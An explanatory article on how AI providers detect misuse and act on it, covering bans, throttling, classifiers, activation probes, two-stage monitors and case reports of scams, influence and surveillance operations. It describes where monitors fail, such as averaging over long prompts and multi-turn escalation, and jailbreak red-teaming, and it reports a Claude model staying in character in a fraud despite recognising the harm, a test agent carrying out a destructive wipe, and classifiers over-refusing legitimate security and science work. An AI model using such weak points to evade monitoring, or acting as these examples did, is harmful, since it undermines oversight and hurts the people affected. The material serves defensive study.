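# Detecting misuse of generative AI and acting on it: stopping interactions, throttling use and blocking users

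## What it means to act after misuse

Companies that offer generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code on request, usually run those models on their own servers, so they can see how people use them and act when someone uses one to cause harm. In a simple case, a user asks a chatbot to write messages for a fake job offer. A monitor, which is any system that checks model use for signs of misuse, flags the conversation. A reviewer at the company reads it, checks the account's other activity and concludes that the user is running a scam, and the company closes the account.

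Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dealt with a similar case. The operators of a recruitment scam, aimed mainly at Eastern Europe, posed as hiring managers from real organisations. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), they submitted clumsy English and asked Claude to make it read like a native speaker's. In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic credits two kinds of tool with helping its team find, investigate and ban the accounts behind such cases. Classifiers are models that score how likely text is to break a rule, and summarisation software condenses large numbers of conversations so that investigators can see patterns in them.

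A misuse investigation can start with an outside tip rather than a monitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company began looking into a Cambodia-based scam network after a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp. The network used the company's ChatGPT to write and translate messages for romance, investment and gambling scams, and to impersonate the police. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and to the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the operators to return. These measures could limit what the scammers did next, but could not recall the messages they had already sent with the model's help.

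### Misuse, and who controls the model

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) adds the condition that the user acts against the developer's intent. This helps separate misuse from misalignment, where the AI system itself knowingly acts against that intent. The extra condition makes little difference for a company that forbids fraud in its terms of service, but it would exclude the harmful use of a tool that someone built for that purpose, which the wider definition includes.

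Both halves of the definition are hard to apply. People disagree about what counts as harm, so Anderljung and Hazell limit themselves to cases that most of society would condemn. Intention is harder to judge, because the text often doesn't show it. A question about the best ways to hack a particular network might come from a criminal or from the security professional who protects it.

A provider can carry out a decision about a user only if it controls access to the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's own servers, and users send requests to it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). The provider can log, limit or refuse those requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), so the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. *Deployment corrections*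 (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident response framework for advanced AI, leaves open models out of its proposals for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, and that hosted models can also leak or be stolen.

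Platforms can also restrict access more or less broadly. Cloud platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI host models for business customers, who build their own products on them. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how such platforms can grant or revoke access for a whole organisation, one project or a single API key. Revoking one key is much narrower than cutting off a company and everyone who uses its product.

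Banning a user does not necessarily stop a system they built with the provider's model. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that a subscriber used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the user, which disrupted the software and design work but did not affect the finished platform, because it ran on local models in the customer's own facilities.

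### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell sort interventions by where they interrupt what they call the Misuse Chain. An intervention can modify the capabilities someone needs to misuse AI, which include the model and whatever else the plan requires. It can also mitigate harm as the misuse reaches its victims, or respond afterwards.

In the job scam example, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and checking customers' identities all modify capabilities. So does making it hard for the scammer to open convincing social media accounts, because the scam needs more than AI. Mitigation happens largely outside the AI company, for example when an email service screens out the messages. Response includes prosecution, compensation and changes to the rules. As one example of a rule change, Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2019 case in which a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI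 language model, to submit 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they had been produced. Partly as a result, the US government added tests to its public comment portal to tell people from software.

Anderljung and Hazell generally expect interventions at later stages to be better targeted. A restriction on capabilities applies long before any harm occurs, when the provider knows little about the user's purpose, so it tends to catch legitimate users as well. For example, a filter that blocks questions about breaking into networks also blocks questions from the people who defend them. Whoever acts later can consider what the user produced and what happened to it.

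The dating-app fraud in Anthropic's 2026 report shows how much that extra knowledge can matter. A China-based studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on apps advertised as fully human, and the personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play product. Neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible in any single exchange, and seeing the whole scheme required looking across accounts, apps and payments. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude's written reasoning did identify the harm, but the reply still stayed in character.

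Waiting until misuse has happened is a poor plan, though, when no later response works well. States try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, for example, because it is very hard to defend against them. Anderljung and Hazell would also act early where the harm could be very large, as with AI-designed toxins, or where a tool does more harm than good, as with DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs.

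Some early measures hardly affect legitimate users. A provider can place a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, in the model's outputs so that others can later trace them. It can also judge users on many outputs instead of one, and investigate those who keep producing suspicious material. Anderljung and Hazell count this as a capability intervention, but it has the main advantage of the later stages because it gives the provider more evidence to act on.

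A ban also spans the stages, since it responds to something the user has already done and removes a capability they would otherwise keep. Anderljung and Hazell, like Bernardi and colleagues, list loss of access among the measures that modify capabilities, while O'Brien and colleagues treat disabling an account as a way to contain an incident. As a response, a ban can be well targeted because the provider can draw on the account's whole history. As a punishment it is mild, since a fraudster loses little more than a subscription. As a limit on capability it works only while the provider can recognise the same person coming back and that person has no good substitute for the model.

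### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues wanted AI companies to have a plan in case a model already in use turns out to be very dangerous, which is rarer and worse than a job scam. But their list of "deployment corrections" also covers everyday enforcement, and they give banning individual problem users as a mild example.

User-based restrictions are the most selective of the five types. A provider can block particular people or groups, or keep an allowlist of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts or software calls in a given period, which reduces the scale of any harm. Capability or feature restrictions limit what the model can do, for example by filtering its outputs, reducing how much text it can process at once, or withdrawing fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). Use-case restrictions prohibit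 certain purposes, such as high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using tools such as a web browser. Shutdown removes everyone's access to the model, temporarily or permanently.

These measures differ most in whom they affect. A blocklist entry restricts the suspected user, while a shutdown disrupts every business that has built a product on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. A provider can impose frequency limits and filters on one account or on all.

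In one invented scenario, a company's response moves from broad restrictions to selective ones. The company raises its hourly limit on prompts and later learns that AI agents running on its model are conducting a campaign to destabilise a small country. It restores the earlier limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. Over several months, it identifies the culprits, adds further restrictions and tracking, and then lifts the general limit.

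Few companies could improvise this well, so O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-step process from cybersecurity:

- **Preparation:** the provider works out which threats to expect, sets thresholds for acting and decides who has the authority to act.
- **Monitoring:** it gathers signals and sorts the alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", such as a security test that someone had approved.
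- **Execution:** it judges how serious the incident is, contains it and then repairs the underlying problem.
- **Follow-up:** it restores service, informs customers and regulators, and finds out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

Containment can come too late. If a user has designed a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, disabling the account contains the incident only if the user has not yet shared the design. Some responses must therefore be automatic, such as an output filter, which has to work before the text reaches the user. A decision to close an account can often wait until a person has read the evidence.

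By 2026 providers had built much of the monitoring step but had not agreed on how to do it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of automated detection, from quick classifiers that screen each exchange to periodic reviews of accumulated logs, but finds no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting. People still have to check the alerts, and automated detection misses a good deal. The paper cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, a different category from misuse, in which humans had reported 38.3% of the incidents. The WhatsApp lead to OpenAI is a similar case.

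There is less evidence on whether the responses work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses to AI incidents in 6,893 database entries drawn from media reports. They caution that a reported restriction may not have been carried out, or may not have been effective.

### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering an output, and a high threshold for severe ones, such as shutdown. To set either threshold, a provider needs to know how often its monitor is wrong. In an invented example, a monitor examines 1,000 conversations, 20 of which involve misuse.

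| | Misuse | Legitimate use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all use that is misuse, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The *detection rate* is the share of misuse that the monitor flags, 18 in 20, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate use that it flags, 49 in 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged use that is misuse, 18 in 67, or about 27%.

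Nearly three in four of the monitor's flags are wrong, despite its apparent accuracy. Legitimate conversations outnumber misuse by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the misuse does. On a large general-purpose service, misuse is probably rarer than 2%, and an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

Anderljung and Hazell use the same quantities to judge whether an intervention is worthwhile. They multiply two ratios:

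Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (detection rate ÷ false positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. A product above 1 favours acting, before counting the cost of the monitor. In the example, the detection rate is 18 times the false positive rate, but real detectors can do far worse. An early OpenAI classifier, which Anderljung and Hazell cite, detected 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, a ratio of about 3.

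If the provider blocks every flagged conversation, and blocking removes all of a conversation's harm or value, the counts and error rates in the table imply that it blocks 20/980 × 90/5, or about 0.37, misuses for every legitimate conversation it blocks. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the average misuse does at least 2.7 times as much harm as the average legitimate conversation does good. A scam that empties someone's savings account easily exceeds that threshold. The calculation doesn't cover closing accounts, because a wrongly flagged user would also lose every later conversation.

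If each conversation belongs to a different account, and the reviewer confirms all 18 real cases and clears 45 of the 49 false alarms, the provider would close 22 accounts, 4 of them wrongly. Review would raise precision from 27% to 82%.

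## Spotting misuse while the model is answering

A live monitor scores a conversation while the model is still answering, which gives the provider a chance to step in before the user has the whole answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a test conversation. A user tells an AI agent that they are resuming the "offboarding" of a billing system and asks it to list what they are about to wipe. The agent makes six tool calls (requests to other software, such as running a command). The user then tells it to overwrite the ledger database with random data so that nobody can recover the original.

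The first message doesn't trigger the monitor, and system administrators routinely make lists like this. The score passes the threshold during the second message, and the monitor flags the request. The agent follows the instruction, and the monitor also flags its reasoning and the command it writes. The provider could stop the response or switch the user to a weaker model at either point.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most chatbots display the text as the model produces it. The monitor therefore has to assess an answer before it is finished. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system, in which one classifier scores the whole prompt and another estimates, at each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful given the text so far. The answer stops the first time that estimate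 passes the threshold. In one test, an implementation error in the software around the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged.

### From token scores to a flag

A single token can get a high score in a perfectly harmless answer. To avoid flagging these isolated spikes, a monitor can keep a moving average of its scores:

A(t) = α × s(t) + (1 − α) × A(t − 1)

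Here s(t) is the score at the current token, A(t − 1) is the average up to the previous token, and α sets how much the newest score counts. Suppose that α is 0.5, the average is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.6. One token that scores 0.9 raises the average to 0.5, which is too low for a flag. If the next token scores 0.1, the average drops to 0.3. If it scores 0.9 instead, the average reaches 0.7 and the monitor flags the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this kind of average in the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system because the monitor then has to store only one number between tokens.

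Averaging a monitor's scores over a whole conversation works badly when the conversation is long, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with prompts that approached a million tokens. A monitor that averaged all the scores missed 99% of the attacks, while one that used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. Looking for the highest score can cause false alarms, because there are many chances for one in a long harmless prompt. A version that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens wrongly flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the ten-token version.

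### Three kinds of monitor

**Text classifiers.** Anthropic's 2025 system scores text with language models trained for that task. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team used other models to write example conversations for each category, translated and paraphrased them to add variety, and trained the classifiers on the results. They can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating more examples.

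The first version was far too cautious, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. About 183 active participants found none in an estimated 3,000 hours or more.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable version for chemical weapons alone. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by an estimated 23.7%. When they applied the same method to a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.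 A provider that wants to monitor more subjects may therefore have to accept several times as many wrongful refusals.

**Language models as judges.** A provider can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the conversation by following written instructions. This requires no special training, and the provider can change its policy by rewriting the instructions. But it is expensive, and Kramár and colleagues point out that checking everything with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service.

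**Activation probes.** As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already done the work of computing h, so the probe adds very little. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*,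 found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because probes read the model's activations. A probe trained on one model does not work on another with different activations. Changing the policy also means retraining the probe, whereas a judge needs only new instructions.

Google uses probes in its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, which cost over 10,000 times as much to run. Each missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and the judge 0.3%, although these rates come from test sets, not the live service. The judge missed 14% of conversations that started harmlessly and became malicious over several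 turns, while the probe missed 26%. Both monitors read only the model's input, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would catch a harmful answer.

### Why the same request can be legitimate

Cybersecurity is a hard subject for any of these monitors because attackers' and defenders' questions overlap. Alfano and colleagues sort cyber techniques into three groups. They treat purely defensive work, such as writing a patch, as harmless, and purely malicious work, such as stealing credentials, as harmful. They treat a third group, which includes scanning a network, as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. Users may also lie about their purpose.

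The billing conversation belongs to this middle group. A company disposing of its own old records might give an agent much the same instructions. Alfano and colleagues also had Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from Moonshot AI, judge the conversation. It scored the destructive request at 55 out of 100 and the agent's response at 50, below its thresholds of 63 and 73, so it flagged neither. It gave no explanation with its scores, so it isn't clear what it missed.

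Kramár and colleagues measured how often this ambiguity hurts legitimate users by collecting harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or a request to check code for vulnerabilities. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of these, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. The probe's higher rate on these requests was partly a choice, because the researchers set its threshold by giving a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack and only 2 to a false alarm on a harmless request that resembles an attack. A monitor like this rarely flags most users, but it wrongly flags security professionals more often.

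Biology poses a similar problem, because someone developing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may both need to know how to grow a virus. Anthropic's constitutions partly avoid the need to judge motive by restricting certain information no matter who asks for it. That gives the classifier a clearer task, but a scientist with a good reason to ask is refused too. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

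More context can help detect misuse. An answer that looks innocent by itself may be plainly harmful when read with the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate prompt and answer classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. A provider can also consider the user's account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had already added activation probes to its cyber monitoring for GPT-5.6. For Astra, it gave its monitors more context on users it considers high-risk, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from their accounts. OpenAI still warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

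### Passing hard cases to a costlier monitor

Most traffic is easy to clear, so a provider can screen everything with a monitor that uses little computing power and pass only the suspicious cases to a stronger one that uses more. The first monitor can have a low threshold for flagging, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't block anyone. In OpenAI's biology monitoring, which Cunningham and colleagues describe for comparison, a fast classifier first checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a monitor that uses more computing power assesses it.

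Anthropic eventually chose a probe for the first stage because it uses much less compute than a small classifier. Suppose the larger text classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. Anthropic first put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units per exchange, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no compute by comparison, and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous total.

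Cunningham and colleagues had people try to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever one method of attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Anthropic system | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
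|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The table gives the cost of each monitor relative to another monitor, so the last system's 3.5% is a share of the earlier design's cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the earlier design added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues estimated to the cost of running the model, the last system would add less than 1%.

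Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from adding the probe, and the two systems without a probe refused even less. The 0.05% comes from a month-long "shadow deployment", in which the monitor ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the flagged queries may have been real misuse, but because nearly all traffic is legitimate, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate.

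The vulnerability counts are small. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and one in the final system, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the exchange classifier improved on the earlier design is somewhat stronger, with 2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design.

The obvious weakness of a two-stage monitor is that the second stage can't catch what the first stage misses. Anthropic set the threshold of its small classifier low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data. In the final system, the second stage also uses the probe's score, weighting it at 55% and the text classifier's at 45%. The combination does better than either alone, apparently because probes and text classifiers make different mistakes.

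Google DeepMind's version clears prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

The monitor in the billing example is the Iris Cyber Probe, which the AI company Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. Probes by themselves tend to do worse than language models, so Alfano and colleagues wanted to make a probe more accurate. They also wanted it to show exactly where in a conversation the harm occurs.

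Iris reads the activations from one layer of Beam. For each token, it compresses 5,120 numbers into 64 and feeds them to a recurrent network, which updates a summary of the conversation. When the agent writes its command to overwrite the database, the score can therefore reflect what the user said several messages earlier. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than a typical language model.

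Alfano and colleagues trained it on 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. A chunk is a single request, action or explanation. The conversations came from deployment data, outside vendors and automated red teaming, in which one model tries to get another to do something harmful. A language model split the conversations into chunks and labelled each one as harmful or harmless using a fixed set of policy questions.

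Many earlier probes were trained on a single label for a whole turn or conversation. Such a label can mark both a harmful request and the refusal that follows it as harmful, so the probe doesn't learn that the refusal is fine. In matched experiments, probes trained on a label for each chunk of text were much better at locating harm than probes trained on one label per conversation, but slightly worse at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm.

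In the main test, Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with several text monitors, including Kimi K3, on 6,282 new conversations, or "traces". They had set every monitor's thresholds on a separate collection of conversations so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
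| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris has a much higher detection rate for individual chunks (first row), but its lead nearly disappears for whole conversations, where one flag anywhere is enough. A provider that only wants to know which conversations to review would therefore gain little from Iris's extra accuracy. That accuracy matters much more to a provider that wants to interrupt the harmful part and let the rest continue.

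Iris also flagged more harmless chunks, which accounts for part of its lead. The 5% limit on false alarms applied only to conversations that were harmless throughout. Iris flagged 0.8% of the chunks in those, but 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations. It still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors across the same range of false positive rates. They also checked some of the apparent false alarms in harmful conversations and thought many contained harm that the labels had missed.

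The test labels also give Iris an advantage because they came from the same process as its training labels, so 93.1% partly measures how well Iris learned to reproduce one particular labeller's decisions. Kimi K3 had only written instructions and a single attempt at each chunk. A text classifier trained on the same million chunks would have been a stronger baseline.

These percentages don't measure whether the first flag came in time. Of the 2,828 conversations that contained harm, Iris raised its first flag before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 and later in 795. It raised no flag in the other 168. So about a third of the harmful conversations had no flag by the end of the first harmful chunk.

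The harmless conversations used for the 5% false positive setting were deliberately difficult, so a public service would probably see fewer false alarms. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the same setting flagged 0.56%. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although it judged each session as a whole while Iris checked every token. A stricter setting, with a 1% limit on the original validation data, reduced Iris's rate on the coding sessions to 0.09%. It also reduced the share of harmful chunks that Iris caught to 65%, so the 93.1% depends heavily on how many false alarms a provider will tolerate.

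Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that an automated system had made against Beam. With Iris, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged would have fallen from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking system had never faced Iris, and might have done better if it could have learned from being caught.

Finally, the probe had little effect on how much text Beam could produce when it ran on separate hardware. Beam was running on four GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, and the probe ran on an additional one. With 64 concurrent users, throughput (the number of tokens the system generates in a given time) fell by 0.6%, though output per GPU fell by about 20% because of the extra chip. When the probe shared one of Beam's four GPUs instead, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

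Throughput also doesn't measure the delay for each user. The system held back every token until its score arrived, so even with the extra GPU, the median time to complete a request rose from 3.16 to 3.50 seconds.

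## Finding misuse in account records

Live monitors mostly judge one conversation at a time, and some misuse looks harmless in a single conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look up suppliers, ask for price quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane", but the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director on how to get European goods to Russian customers despite European trade controls. A reviewer who read the whole account could see that the quotes were part of this effort.

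Sometimes misuse shows in how much a user generates. One person in Bangladesh ran a program that asked Claude for invented political news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for images. A single made-up headline could be satire or a school exercise, but this user generated at least 1,500. The work was spread over 29 accounts, so only someone who knew the accounts were linked could see the full volume.

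Providers look for such patterns by reviewing stored records. This is called asynchronous review because it doesn't have to keep pace with the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company as focusing on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions.

### From stored flags to an investigation

A provider can store the flags from its live monitors, including flags too weak to justify stopping a response, and count them for each account. Counting can make a poor monitor useful. Suppose a monitor catches 20% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones, and the provider reviews any account with five or more flags in a month. A user who has 40 harmful conversations that month has a 92% chance of being reviewed, while a legitimate user who has 100 conversations has about a 1 in 6,000 chance.

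That calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are spread randomly across users, but in practice it repeatedly flags the same people by mistake. At the 6.7% rate that Kramár and colleagues measured on harmless requests resembling attacks, a security professional who made 100 such requests in a month would have about an 80% chance of receiving at least five flags. A provider relying on the count would put that person in the same queue as criminals and would need other evidence to tell them apart.

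An account in the queue may contain thousands of messages. A language model can summarise them, which saves time and can limit how much of a conversation staff read. Human investigators then look for an explanation that fits the whole record, often using evidence from outside it. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 news websites that appeared independent to one Claude account and a French advertising agency. The operators had registered the sites' domains within the same ten weeks and hosted them together.

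A successful block can also lead to an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for a project to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The project was due to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had stopped every exchange. It found that the requests came through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

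In August 2026, OpenAI described an investigation that widened in a similar way. Its investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and found a Russian influence operation built around a website of copied and misattributed academic work.

### What triggers human review at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, among others, through its Azure cloud service. In Microsoft's published procedure, classifiers look for harmful content in prompts and answers and rate its severity. A second system scores the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model therefore raise the score.

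When signs of abuse appear, Microsoft may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, which an AI model does by default. Microsoft's staff take over when the model's confidence in a complex case is too low or when automated review isn't available. According to Microsoft's data policy, they can open only content that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

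Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers who use Gemini models through its API, gives more weight to persistent misuse. Automated systems scan for prohibited content, and authorised staff may manually review a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". Staff may also check individual prompts and outputs that the filters have flagged, and confirm or correct the filters' decision. Google keeps this material for 55 days, so when misuse develops slowly, the earliest records may be gone before anyone reviews them.

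Neither company publishes the score or number of flags that leads to a review. Publishing these thresholds would help people stay just below them, but without them outsiders can't judge how sensitive either system is. Microsoft brings in a human reviewer when the AI reviewer is uncertain, so a case that the AI confidently but wrongly clears may never reach a person. Some customers with highly confidential data can also opt out of human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

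A business customer may have thousands of users. Microsoft runs its abuse monitoring on the customer's whole Azure resource, so one person's misuse of a popular app is mixed in with everyone else's activity. Microsoft also offers customers a separate tool that ranks their users by signs of abuse. According to Microsoft's instructions, the tool depends on the customer sending an identifier for each user with the requests.

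### Linking accounts

An investigator can connect accounts by comparing details such as the payment card, phone number or device used to open them. Shared text is another clue, especially if it is long. Two strangers might both ask Claude to translate a news story, but they are unlikely to send the same three pages of instructions.

In a case involving the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, Anthropic thought the users were probably centrally directed, though it couldn't establish how much control there was. The users didn't share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate. But every workspace used the same working methods, and the users kept referring to the organisation's leadership and to approval by a committee. At least four of them worked for media outlets belonging to the group's political wing.

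Other links are weaker. In one group of Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic found that two operations had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through its own servers. Many unrelated customers can share an exit point, so this would prove little without other evidence. In another case, an account on X had posted the same images as accounts from an earlier Chinese influence operation, but OpenAI called the overlap insufficient to conclusively establish a connection.

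A provider's records can sometimes link activities that look unrelated from outside. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes an operation that posted tweets and placed long articles in Latin American publications. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that his team could not have connected the two without seeing how the operators used AI.

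Account records can also point to the wrong person. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign in the spring of 2026 entirely on stolen API keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic also investigated an account over research on the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so adding up its flags would have combined the behaviour of different people.

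Linking can affect accounts that contain no misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian team that was developing software for attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Its practice in weapons cases was to ban every account it could link to the people involved. The eight accounts were against Anthropic's rules anyway because it doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but in a permitted country the link would have been the only reason to close them.

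### Three of Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities without permission.

**An espionage group.** Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in the city of Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. At least two of the operators were undergraduates. The group searched for unknown flaws in security products, which legitimate researchers also do, but it also tried to break into government-owned devices of the same types, which ruled out the innocent explanation for the research. Anthropic banned the accounts, but doesn't say when or what first brought the group to its attention.

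In June 2026 Anthropic banned the account of a surveillance vendor that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The vendor submitted about 25 posts at a time and asked for the authors' locations, demographic groups and political leanings. A market researcher might make a similar request, but the vendor also sorted people into supporters and opponents of the government, produced briefings that resembled official reports, and prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts.

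The work closely matched a brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. The brochure came from S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance company, and Anthropic concluded that S2T, or someone acting for it, was behind the account. The platform was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. Anthropic again doesn't identify the first signal that led it to the account.

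**A distillation campaign.** In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers, often to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. Anthropic attributes the largest illicit distillation campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and believes that Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to help train its Qwen models.

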